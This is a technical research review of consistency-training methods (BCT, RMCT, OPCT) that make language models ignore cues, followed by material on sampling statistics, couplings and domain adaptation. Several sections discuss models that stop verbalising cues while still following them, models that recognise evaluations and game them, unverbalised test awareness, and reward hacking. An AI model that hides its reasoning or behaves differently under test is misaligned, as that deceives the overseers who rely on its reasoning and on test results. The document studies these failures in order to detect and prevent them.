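OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* reports that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of its misbehaviour but led it to hide its intent. BCT has no such explicit penalty, but its choice of targets can have a similar effect.

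### BCT and rate matching compared

To test for obfuscation, Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT OSS 20B with BCT and with RMCT, which rewards only an equal rate of picking the suggested option. In the training cue, the user presented an argument for a wrong option and claimed to have read the argument somewhere. The models trained on LogiQA and HellaSwag, two fairly easy question sets on logic and common sense, and were tested on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set written for experts.

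Besides the trained cue, the tests used five cues that the models had not met in training:

- The user suggests a wrong answer.
- The prompt includes an irrelevant fact about a wrong option.
- The prompt starts with example questions that all have wrong answers.
- A black square marks the right option in the examples but a wrong option in the test question.
- An earlier turn of the conversation shows the model already giving a wrong answer, and the user asks it to explain its reasoning.

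For each test question, Imran and colleagues sampled one response to the clean prompt and one to the cued prompt. The switch rate is the share of questions on which only the cued response picks the option the cue suggests. The verbalisation rate is the share of those cued responses with any text that would not make sense without the cue. They excluded other responses from the verbalisation rate because a model that has truly stopped following a cue has no influence to verbalise.

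The table compares each trained model with the original. "No drop" and "no change" mean that any difference was not statistically significant.

| | Switching, trained cue | Switching, other cues | Verbalisation, trained cue | Verbalisation, other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BCT | Large drop | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| Llama, RMCT | Smaller drop | Similar drop | No drop | No drop |
| GPT OSS, BCT | Large drop | No change | Drop | Drop |
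| GPT OSS, RMCT | Smaller drop | Drop | Drop | Rise |

BCT worked better on the trained cue, but it reduced verbalisation on both models, including for cues not used in training. On GPT OSS, it also failed to reduce switching on the other cues, mainly because it made the model more likely to stick to the wrong answer from the earlier turn. RMCT significantly reduced verbalisation only on GPT OSS's trained cue.

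Imran and colleagues also ran controls in which both prompts of each pair were clean. BCT's control left verbalisation close to its original rate, so the drop came from the consistency target and not from fine-tuning in general. When they trained on two cues at once and added the wrongly answered examples, BCT again cut verbalisation substantially, and RMCT cut it much less.

The paper plots these rates without printing the numbers. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, recalculated some of RMCT's switch rates from the released logs, apparently for Llama, the only model that both papers study. On the trained cue, the rate fell from 65% to about 34% with the lowest of three learning rates and to about 14% with the middle one. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the training at the middle rate, however, the switch rate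 fell only to about 36%. RMCT evidently reduces cue following, but a single training run does not reliably show by how much.

RMCT also used much more computing power than BCT, since it had to sample thousands of responses of up to 20,480 tokens each.

### Whether the silence is really obfuscation

A model's verbalisation rate can fall even if it is hiding nothing. Each answer is a single random sample, so some switches happen by chance. Once training has weakened the cue's effect, chance accounts for a larger share of the remaining switches, and a model has less reason to mention a cue that played no part. This could explain some of BCT's drop in verbalisation, but probably not all of it, because on cues Llama was not trained on, the two methods reduced switching by about the same amount, yet only BCT significantly reduced verbalisation.

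The measure is also lenient. Imran and colleagues point out that it counts even oblique references to the cue, which a monitor who didn't know to look for it might miss. A response can also mention an argument without stating that the argument decided the answer. Since this leniency inflates the original model's rate too, monitors may lose less useful information from BCT than the drop suggests.

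Rewarding only outcomes does not fully protect the reasoning either. Imran and colleagues cite Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), who found two ways such rewards can change it. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise to producing safe-looking reasoning. Second, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning. RMCT removes the direct pressure against mentioning the cue, but not these indirect pressures.

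The experiment was narrow. Both models are far less capable than frontier models, all the questions were multiple-choice, and the error bars reflect variation between responses but not between repeated training runs.

Other researchers found the same side effect of BCT in a harsher setting. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), reinforcement learning rewarded models for following cues. All of the models learned to follow them at similarly high rates, including one first trained with BCT. That model mentioned the cue only 1% of the time, compared with 12% for a model without BCT. A third model, first trained to acknowledge the influence of cues, mentioned them 94% of the time. The strong incentive to follow cues overcame BCT's protection against following them, but the BCT model still rarely mentioned them.

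### Consistent on the training pairs and not elsewhere

Even a consistency loss of zero guarantees nothing about pairs outside the training data. The post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* makes the same point about tests in general, since some of the policies that look the same on a test may behave differently in deployment.

Gupta and colleagues showed how narrow the effect of training can be when they moved the cue to another part of the prompt. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B with BCT, ACT, RMCT and a method that matches attention patterns. All 1,213 training prompts had a cue such as "I believe the answer is B" before the question. They then tested each model on questions it could answer correctly without a cue, and measured how often a wrong cue changed its answer. The table gives the percentage of the cue's effect that training removed from Llama, for cues worded like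 those in training.

| Position of the cue | BCT | ACT | Attention matching | RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question, as in training | 66 | 92 | 93 | 97 |
| Just before the answer options | 34 | 73 | 69 | 93 |
| Just after the answer options | −17 | 8 | 6 | 77 |
| At the end of the prompt | −24 | 5 | 2 | 65 |

ACT seems to solve the problem almost completely in the first row but does almost nothing in the last. The negative numbers mean that BCT made Llama follow late cues more often than before. Late cues tend to be stronger, but this does not explain the pattern. When Gupta and colleagues compared only early and late cues that had been about equally effective on the original Llama, ACT still removed 82% of the early cues' effect and 17% of the late cues' effect.

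Broader training pairs help, but not reliably. The original BCT recipe of Chua and colleagues varied the position of the cue. When Gupta and colleagues did the same, BCT removed 93% of the effect of cues at the end of the prompt on Gemma, up from 18%. On Llama, it removed 55% of that effect instead of increasing it, but the share it removed for cues before the question fell from 72% to 38%. Other training choices also matter. A version of BCT that computed the loss only on the response, used no ordinary instruction data and had a learning rate ten times higher removed 85% of the effect of cues at the end of the prompt on Gemma, even though every training cue came first.

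RMCT worked well on Llama but not on Gemma, where it made the model answer D on more than half of the clean test questions. A model that prefers D will seem to resist any cue that names another letter. After correcting for this preference, Gupta and colleagues found that RMCT removed only 18% of the effect of cues placed just after the options. In some earlier runs, the model collapsed to giving the same letter every time, which satisfies rate matching perfectly because the clean and cued rates are equal for every option. Adding the optional anchor reward, which Imran and colleagues had left out, prevented the strong preference for one letter.

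Tests that use only wrong cues miss another side effect, which is that the model also largely stops following correct ones. On questions that Gemma got wrong by itself, it originally followed a cue naming the correct answer 62% of the time, but only 6% of the time after BCT. When the cue named a different wrong answer, the rate at which Gemma followed it fell from 57% to 5%. The other methods had similar effects, unsurprisingly, since a model that ignores a cue will ignore it even when it is right. Invariance is therefore the wrong target for developers who want a model to accept good suggestions and reject bad ones.

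Consistency training also seems to weaken the mechanism behind cue following without removing it. Gupta and colleagues had previously found that a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, carry the cue to the answer. After training, resetting these heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors caused by cues, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The models in this experiment gave a letter without any reasoning, so the results provide no evidence about verbalisation.

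### When the cue is a sign of a test

Silence and narrow coverage are more serious when the cue is a sign that someone is testing the model. Developers rely on tests to predict how a model will behave in deployment, and the prediction fails if the model recognises a test and behaves strategically to get a better outcome. *A framework for eval awareness* calls this behaviour evaluation gaming. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes evidence that models do act on recognising a test. Covert behaviour became more common when researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning, and less common when they inserted such thoughts.

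Evaluators currently look for signs that a model knows it is being tested by reading what it writes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) counts how often a model mentions, without prompting, that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model spoke of being tested too often for the results to be reliable. If the model had recognized the tests without saying so, the evaluator might have trusted the results.

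These mentions are an imperfect signal. Heidari and colleagues found that a simple classifier could partly distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations using the internal activations of six open-weight models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it recognised a test, and the classifier's scores hardly predicted which responses did contain one. Montoya, Haskins and Adams report in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that models trained to behave differently under test can continue to do so after all detectable mentions of the test have disappeared.

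Tim Hua, a researcher who has studied how to suppress this recognition, proposes training a model to behave well in every situation, whether or not it thinks the situation is real. In *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a post about an Anthropic model, Hua suggests training on openly hypothetical scenarios and then using consistency training to enforce the same behaviour in realistic ones. Hua is "not super confident" about the proposal.

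Jannes Elstner, a co-author of the RMCT paper, replied that this could teach a model to hide what it knows. A user's guess at the answer should not affect a model's reasoning about chemistry, but a sign that it is being tested is true information about its situation. BCT would train the model to write its reasoning as if it had not seen that sign. Elstner worried most that the model might generalise from this and learn to keep a whole category of information out of its reasoning. He admitted that the two kinds of cue are not entirely distinct, and suggested reinforcement learning on the final action alone, which would leave the model free to mention the test.

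RMCT fits that description, and its developers argue for using it with deployment-like prompts as the reference. Suppose a model breaks some rule in 2% of its responses to test-like prompts and 10% of its responses to deployment-like ones. RMCT would train it to break the rule more often in tests, until that rate also reached 10%. The developer could then measure the real problem and reduce it with ordinary safety training. If the tests were the reference, the rate on deployment-like prompts would fall towards 2%. That would be better if the improvement extended to real use, but otherwise every test would show 2% while users still experienced 10%. Deployment behaviour is not a safe reference either, because consistency training can amplify existing misbehaviour, as Africa and Mani found.

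An outcome-based reward answers the objection about silence reasonably well, but it does not solve the problem of coverage. Elstner doubts that such training would have much effect, because a model may come to treat every training prompt as a test. It would then behave identically on both versions of each prompt, leaving no difference for the reward to reduce, and might still behave differently with real users. The dispute is therefore largely about whether developers can include training prompts that the model takes for real use.

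RMCT's developers share some of this doubt. They warn that if other training gives a model a strong reason to behave differently under test, it may learn to appear consistent only where it is trained and checked for consistency. For now, they recommend against making consistency training a standard part of alignment training. They suggest keeping a consistency-trained copy alongside the main model and comparing the two on the same tests. A large difference would suggest that the main model is responding to signs that it is being tested, although it could also be a side effect of the extra training.

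## Invariance in models whose answers vary from sample to sample

A more basic difficulty with training for identical responses is that a language model samples its answers, so two responses can differ even if the cue has no effect.

### What an agreement score measures

Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, with or without the cue. A tester samples one response to each version of the prompt and checks whether they match. The chance of a match is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, so the cue appears to change almost half of the answers when it changes nothing. In general, if $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of clean and cued answers, two independent answers agree with probability

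$$\sum_y P(y)\,Q(y)$$

Agreement is also a bad training target. If the clean behaviour stays at 60/40, a model that always answers A to the cued prompt agrees 60% of the time, while a model that copies the clean distribution exactly agrees only 52% of the time. If the clean behaviour can change too, answering A every time to both prompts gives perfect agreement. Rewarding agreement therefore pushes the model towards determinism. Flip-Flop Consistency, which trains a model to give its majority answer in every format, has this effect by design. Agreement is nearly useless as a score for free text, because even if two draws match at each token with probability 0.9, two 100-token responses are identical only about once in 38,000 attempts.

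The invariance rate that Han and colleagues report for OPCT is an agreement score of this kind. They measured it with greedy decoding (temperature 0), in which the model takes the most likely token at every step, so sampling noise does not lower their figures. But greedy decoding can exaggerate small changes in probability and hide large ones. The answer flips if the cue lowers the probability of A from 51% to 49%, but stays the same if the cue lowers it from 95% to 55%.

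Imran and colleagues compare single responses, so their switch rates contain sampling noise, as they acknowledge. If the model picks the suggested option at rate $p$ without the cue and $q$ with it, it switches towards that option with probability $q(1-p)$ and away from it with probability $p(1-q)$. A model that ignores the cue and picks the option 25% of the time would still switch towards it on 19% of questions. It would switch away equally often, because the difference between the two switch rates is $q - p$. Switches away from the suggestion were rare in their data, so chance cannot explain most of the switching in the untrained models.

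### Comparing the distributions

One repair is to compare $P$ with $Q$ for each pair of prompts, instead of comparing single responses. Agreement scores can still help if the tester also measures how often the model agrees with itself:

$$\sum_y \big(P(y) - Q(y)\big)^2 = \sum_y P(y)^2 + \sum_y Q(y)^2 - 2\sum_y P(y)\,Q(y)$$

The right-hand side adds the agreement between two clean responses to the agreement between two cued responses, then subtracts twice the agreement between a clean response and a cued one. For the model that ignores the cue, the result is 0.52 + 0.52 − 1.04 = 0. If the cue shifts the model to 50/50, the result is 0.52 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.02. The result is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and estimating it takes at least two responses to each version.

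When the answer is a single letter, a tester can often read its probability directly from the model. This shortcut needs checking, because Gupta and colleagues found that, on up to a fifth of prompts, the answer read from the first output token differed from the one the model went on to generate. The shortcut also fails when the model reasons before answering, because the probability of each letter then depends on the reasoning.

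For longer responses, the model's predictions can be compared token by token. Demir and colleagues tested Response Matching, which takes a response sampled from either prompt and computes the next-token distribution at each position under both prompts, given the same preceding text. It then penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, averaged over positions. If the model chooses between two options 60/40 under both prompts, the penalty is zero, so it doesn't push the model to become deterministic. However, the method also penalises harmless differences, such as a changed name or pronoun.

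### Sharing the random numbers

The other repair is to use the same randomness for both prompts. This is a coupling, a way of drawing two answers jointly so that each still has its own correct distribution. For example, if the clean answers are split 60/40 between A and B and the cued answers 50/50, we can draw one random number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the clean answer be A if $u < 0.6$ and the cued answer be A if $u < 0.5$. The answers differ only when $u$ falls between 0.5 and 0.6, so they agree 90% of the time.

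No coupling can do better. Two answers can both equal $y$ at most as often as the less frequent of the two produces $y$, so the best possible agreement is

$$\sum_y \min\big(P(y), Q(y)\big) = 1 - D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q)$$

*Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) describes this as a well-known result. Here the total variation distance is 0.1. A perverse coupling can also make agreement much worse, as the calculation of Fawkes and Evans for two yes-or-no distributions shows:

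| Clean answer, cued answer | Best coupling | Independent draws | Worst coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A, B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B, A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B, B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Chance of agreement | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

In all three columns, the clean answer is A 60% of the time and the cued answer is A 50% of the time.

With more than two options, making the answers to two prompts agree as often as possible generally requires knowing both distributions before drawing either answer. Gumbel-max sampling couples the answers without that knowledge. For each option $j$, the sampler draws a random number $u_j$ between 0 and 1, converts it to noise $g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$, and picks the option with the highest value of $\log p_j + g_j$. It therefore picks each option with probability exactly $p_j$. To couple two prompts, the sampler uses the same noise for both and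 changes only the probabilities.

Suppose the noise is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. On the clean prompt, A scores log 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.31 and B scores log 0.4 + 0.5 = −0.42, so the model answers A. On the cued prompt, A scores −0.49 and B scores −0.19, so it answers B. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) proves that this coupling has a property called counterfactual stability, which makes it a sensible choice. With the noise fixed, the answer can change only to an option whose probability has risen relative to that of the original answer.

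If $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of probabilities, Gumbel-max answers agree with probability

$$\sum_j \frac{1}{\sum_k \max(p_k/p_j,\; q_k/q_j)}$$

This is never less than $(1 - D_{\mathrm{TV}})/(1 + D_{\mathrm{TV}})$. With two options it equals the best possible agreement. The question about the atmosphere has three, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 on the clean prompt and 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50 on the cued one:

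| How the sampler draws the two answers | Chance that they agree |
|---|---|
| Best possible coupling | 0.55 |
| Gumbel-max with shared noise | 0.49 |
| One shared number, with A, B and C laid out in order | 0.35 |
| Independent draws | 0.29 |
| Worst possible coupling | 0.05 |

### Shared randomness in language models

A language model can use Gumbel-max sampling to choose every token. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses this to estimate how an existing text would have read if the model had been altered. It infers noise that could have produced the text, then replays that noise through the altered model. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) changes the prompt instead. It recovers the noise behind a piece of student writing, prompts the model for writing that would earn a different score, and replays the noise so that the new text stays close to the original. Replacing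 the target score with a cue would give the comparison needed to test invariance.

Sharing the noise can also make tests cheaper. If $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of two responses, then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{independent}}(R - R') = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}}(R - R') + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(R, R')$$

When the same noise tends to make both responses right or both wrong, the covariance is positive and the difference varies less. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this reduces the number of samples needed to compare different models on the same questions. With shared noise, comparing Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on computer science questions took 40% fewer samples to reach the same error. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and vanished for very different ones.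 If a model largely ignores a cue, its responses with and without the cue should behave like those of two very similar models, so large reductions seem plausible, but the experiments did not compare prompts.

The method takes almost no extra work. The default sampler in PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, already uses Gumbel-max, so a tester only has to run both prompts with the same random seed. However, a server's rounding errors can depend on which other requests it processes in the same batch. Imran and colleagues therefore say that removing sampling noise from their switch rates would require both fixed seeds and software whose results do not depend on the batch.

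### Why agreement depends on the coupling

Ordinary samplers use the prompt only to compute probabilities, then combine those probabilities with random noise to choose a token. If two prompts give identical probabilities at every step, the same noise produces the same response. For these samplers, the same-distribution condition therefore implies the same-draw condition, although it does not in general. The earlier counterexample, in which the cue reversed which side of a coin meant A, requires a sampler that also uses the prompt to decide how noise maps to tokens, which ordinary samplers do not do.

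The choice of coupling matters when invariance is only approximate. In the two-option example, a tester could report that the cue changes 10%, 50% or 90% of answers, and each figure would be correct for some coupling. The tester cannot tell from the observed answers which coupling is right, because every mechanism that reproduces the two distributions fits those answers equally well. Silva made the same objection about people, since nobody can observe a person's outcomes in two different worlds together, although a language model's developer can choose the sampler.

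A difference in average rates does not have this problem, since the average of $R - R'$ is the same under every coupling. Win rates do, because a win depends on both scores at once. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts. The models give the preferred answer with these probabilities:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Rank, independent draws | Rank, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
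| Model 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 3 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 2 | 3 |
| Model 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1 | 2 |

They also saw rankings change in practice, on 500 open-ended questions judged by GPT-4o. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model tied with a compressed version of itself under independent sampling but ranked above it under shared noise.

For most purposes, "identical behaviour" in a model that samples its answers should mean identical distributions of answers. Each user gets fresh random numbers, so a user's chance of a given answer depends only on the distribution. Shared noise, where the runs being compared use the same random numbers, is better seen as a measuring technique.

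### What each loss teaches

Training on sampled clean responses, as BCT does, favors matching the distribution of clean answers, whereas an agreement score favors always giving the most common one. The average loss is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_y P(y) \log Q(y)$, where $P$ is the distribution of clean answers and $Q$ is the trained model's distribution. This loss is lowest when $Q = P$. If the clean answers are split 60/40 between A and B, copying that split gives a loss of 0.67 and an agreement of 0.52. Answering A 99% of the time would raise agreement to 0.60, but it would also raise the loss to 1.85.

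This holds when the training data contain many responses to each prompt. With one stored response per prompt, the loss on that prompt is lowest when the model gives the stored response every time. If a model memorises one response to each of many prompts with a 60/40 split between A and B, it will learn to always answer A on about 60% of them and always B on the rest. The average rate across prompts is still right, which satisfies the same-average condition, but the cued distribution is on average 0.48 away from the clean one in total variation, which badly violates the same-distribution condition.

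How far this happens depends on how much the model memorises. In one pass over thousands of varied prompts, it probably memorises little. Memorisation was more likely in the BCT jailbreak runs of Han and colleagues, which used 100 harmful requests, one stored response per prompt and five to nine passes. In their sycophancy experiment, the supervised baseline made a single pass, but its targets were greedy. For two of the three models, 4,998 stored answers were used as targets for 14,222 cued prompts. Even unlimited data of this kind would teach the model to always give the greedy answer, because the other answers never appear. Testing at temperature 0 should have favoured this baseline, since greedy answers are what it was trained to give, yet OPCT still did better.

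A control experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that the limited number of training samples affects the result. They trained each model on its own sampled answers to prompts without the cue. With unlimited samples, this should not change the model, because it would be learning a distribution it already has. But the control reduced Gemma's following of the trained cue by two thirds as much as BCT did, and it made Llama follow the cue more. These changes could also come from the instruction data written by other models in the training mix, or from computing the loss on the prompt text.

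OPCT minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which is also zero only when $Q = P$. The two losses differ in how they penalise a model that falls short. Suppose the clean model answers A 60% of the time, B 39.9% and C 0.1%:

| Cued answers (A / B / C) | BCT's divergence | OPCT's divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 98.9% / 1% / 0.1% | 1.17 | 0.46 |
| 54% / 36% / 10% | 0.10 | 0.37 |

BCT's loss penalizes dropping an old answer more heavily than OPCT's does, while OPCT's loss penalizes adding a new one more heavily. OPCT's penalty seems better suited to sycophancy, where the usual failure is a wrong answer that appears only with the cue. However, OPCT does less to preserve variety. A model that always answered A would have an OPCT loss of only 0.51, but its BCT loss would be infinite.

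With accurate rate estimates, rate matching does not reward determinism, since a clean rate of 40% gives a target of 40%. But it has no single optimum, because it does not constrain the rest of the distribution, which depends on where training started, on noise, and on any additional penalty. Imran and colleagues used a small KL penalty that discourages the model from moving far from a fixed reference policy.

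### How many responses a rate needs

Rates are easy to define but expensive to compare. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level, a tester needs this many independent responses to each version of the prompt:

| Clean rate | Cued rate | Responses per version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 93 |
| 50% | 60% | 388 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,565 |
| 50% | 51% | about 39,200 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of responses needed to detect it. With the 128 responses per version that Imran and colleagues sampled, a gap between 50% and 55% on a single question would reach significance only about 13% of the time. Pooling their 64 questions gives 8,192 responses per version, more than enough to detect an average gap of five points. Noise in the single-question estimates matters less in training than in testing, because errors for different questions tend to cancel over many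 updates.

Comparing versions of the same question reduces the number of response pairs needed, even without shared noise. Suppose the trait's clean rate is 10% on half of the questions and 90% on the other half, and the cue adds five percentage points to each. The overall rates are again 50% and 55%, but differences between questions no longer add noise, so about 560 pairs are enough. If the answer is a single choice between two options with rates of 50% and 55%, shared noise would reduce the 1,565 to about 160. Sampling is also least necessary in this case because, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out, one could read off the two probabilities directly.

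Sampling noise also makes invariant models look inconsistent. If a model gives a particular answer 50% of the time on both versions of a question and a tester samples 16 responses to each, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the observed rates is 18 percentage points. With 128 responses to each, it is still 6 points. Averaging the absolute gaps over many questions does not remove this error, because gaps in opposite directions don't cancel.

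### Why a response must not judge itself

A related error affects training, because RMCT scores each of its $N$ responses against an average $\hat{p}$ that includes that response. Demir and colleagues avoid this bias in their own method by using the leave-one-out mean, which is calculated from the other $N - 1$ responses. For a trait $T_i$ that is 1 or 0, the corrected RMCT reward would be

$$r_i = -\,(\hat{p}_{-i} - p_{\text{ref}})(T_i - \hat{p}_{-i})$$

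where $\hat{p}_{-i}$ leaves out response $i$. Because $\hat{p}_{-i}$ is independent of that response, the average update points in exactly the right direction.

One can calculate what happens without the correction. Write $p$ for the true cued rate. The reward then acts, on average, as if the gap were

$$(p - p_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{1 - 2p}{N}$$

The extra term pushes rates below 50% down and rates above 50% up. Training stops where the whole expression is zero, at $p = (N p_{\text{ref}} - 1)/(N - 2)$, or at 0 if that value is negative. Ignoring GRPO's rescaling and any other penalty, the cued rate settles here:

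| Responses per prompt | Clean rate of 40% | Clean rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 0% |
| 16 | 38.6% | 4.3% |
| 128 | 39.8% | 9.4% |

So rate matching with small groups also rewards determinism, though much less directly than an agreement score does. With 128 responses per group the bias hardly matters, but a developer who saves money by sampling only four would train the model to the wrong rate.

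Leaving a response out does not help with every reward. The forward KL reward that Kulkarni and colleagues use divides the target frequency of a category by its observed frequency. A category with only one response in the group has a leave-one-out frequency of zero, which would make the reward infinite. Counting the response itself keeps the observed frequency at $1/N$ or higher but introduces some bias.

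### Rates that change with the temperature

A rate also depends on the sampler's settings. At temperature $\tau$, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. Suppose a model answers the clean prompt with A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the cued prompt with A 30%, B 40% and C 30%. For single-token answers, the rate of picking B is:

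| Temperature | Clean prompt | Cued prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 47% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

Rate matching at temperature 1 would make no correction, even though the cue changes the answer every time at temperature 0. If the two prompts had the same next-token distribution at every step, they would match at every temperature. This is an advantage of instance-level invariance, but near-matches don't fully share it, because a small shift between two answers with probabilities of 51% and 49% can still change which one greedy decoding picks.

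Experiments often train and test with different sampling settings. Gupta and colleagues trained RMCT on sampled answers but tested it on greedy ones, which may have exaggerated the rate-matched Gemma's preference for the letter D. A model that slightly favours D on a question will answer D every time under greedy decoding. For sycophancy, Han and colleagues sampled OPCT's training responses at temperature 0.7 and tested at 0. For jailbreaks, they trained the two Qwen models at 1.5 and tested them at 0 or 0.6. Demir and colleagues trained and tested at temperature 1, but during testing they sampled only from the 20 most likely tokens and excluded the least likely of those. A developer who matches rates should measure them with the settings users will get, and measure them again if those settings change.

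## Matching without pairs: the evidence from domain adaptation

A developer who wants a chatbot to ignore a user's opinion can make a pair of prompts by copying the prompt and deleting the opinion. Other differences are much harder to remove. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith et al., 2021) describes a research centre that trains a classifier to read diagnoses from the clinical notes of several hospitals. The hospitals write in different styles, and the classifier relies partly on formatting, so it is less accurate at hospitals that were not in the training data. The centre can't pair these notes the way the developer pairs prompts, because nobody has the note that a doctor at another hospital would have written about the same patient.

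Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with this problem. The developer has labelled examples from one distribution, the source domain, and unlabelled examples from another, the target domain, and wants a classifier that makes few errors in the target domain. Because no example appears in both domains, the most popular methods train the model until its internal representations of source and target inputs have similar distributions.

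### The bound behind the methods

The theory comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ in the source and target domains, and let $\varepsilon_S(h, h')$ and $\varepsilon_T(h, h')$ be the shares of inputs on which two classifiers disagree. For every classifier $h$ in a set $\mathcal{H}$,

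$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d + \lambda^*$$

Here $d$ is the largest difference between $\varepsilon_S(h, h')$ and $\varepsilon_T(h, h')$ for any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. The term $\lambda^*$ is the lowest total error, added over both domains, that a single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. (With finite samples there is also a term for estimation error.)

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda^*$. Whenever $h$ is wrong about a target input, either $h$ disagrees with $h^*$ or $h^*$ is wrong too, so $\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h, h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*)$. The disagreement between $h$ and $h^*$ is at most $d$ higher in the target domain than in the source domain, so $\varepsilon_T(h, h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h, h^*) + d$. In the source domain, $h$ and $h^*$ can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong, so $\varepsilon_S(h,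 h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

A developer can estimate the first two terms without target labels. If the source error is 5% and $d$ is 10%, the target error is at most 15% plus $\lambda^*$. Estimating $\lambda^*$ would require target labels, so the methods reduce the other two terms and assume that $\lambda^*$ stays small, an assumption that causes most of their failures.

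### Training against a domain classifier

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) turned the bound into a training method. It estimates the distance between the domains by training a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier's error rate is $e$, the estimated distance is $2(1 - 2e)$, which is 2 when the classifier is always right and 0 when it does no better than chance.

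Their network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation. A label predictor and a domain classifier both work from that representation. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of inputs, half from the source domain with labels and half from the target domain without.
2. Compute the representation of every input.
3. Predict the labels of the source inputs and the domain of all the inputs.
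4. Update the label predictor to make better label predictions and the domain classifier to make better domain predictions.
5. Update the feature extractor to make the label predictions better and the domain predictions worse.

The feature extractor therefore minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} - \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the domain term gets. Ganin and colleagues implement the minus sign with a "gradient reversal layer" between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. This layer passes the representation forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back, so ordinary training software can do the rest. In their image experiments they raised $\alpha$ gradually from 0 to 1, because the domain classifier gives a noisy signal early in training.

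The table shows the percentage of target images that each network classified correctly. The last column is for a network trained on labelled target images, which the adapted network is not trained on.

| Source → target | Source only | Adversarial | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits → same digits over photographs | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 |
| Synthetic numbers → house numbers | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
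| House numbers → handwritten digits | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 |
| Synthetic road signs → real road signs | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 |

These are large gains for a method that uses no target labels. But the method failed when Ganin and colleagues reversed the third task. A network trained on handwritten digits got about 25% of house numbers right, and adaptation did not improve on this.

The gains were much smaller on text. Ganin and colleagues trained small networks to predict whether an Amazon review gave a product more than three stars, transferring from one type of product to another. Averaged over twelve such tasks, accuracy was 76.1% without adversarial training and 76.3% with it. Using features from a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct inputs from corrupted copies, raised these figures to 80.3% and 81.3%. Ganin and colleagues note that the autoencoder improved accuracy even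 though it made the two domains easier to tell apart. This is consistent with the theory, because the bound is only an upper limit on error.

### Matching with kernels

The other main method needs no second classifier. Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, measure the distance between the domains with a kernel, a function $k(z, z')$ that scores how similar two representations are. If $s$ and $s'$ are independent draws from the source domain and $t$ and $t'$ from the target domain, the squared distance is

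$$\mathbb{E}[k(s, s')] + \mathbb{E}[k(t, t')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(s, t)]$$

This is called the maximum mean discrepancy. It compares the similarity of inputs within each domain with their similarity across domains. If $k$ is 1 for identical representations and 0 otherwise, it reduces to the comparison of agreement scores that tests whether two answer distributions are equal. For a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

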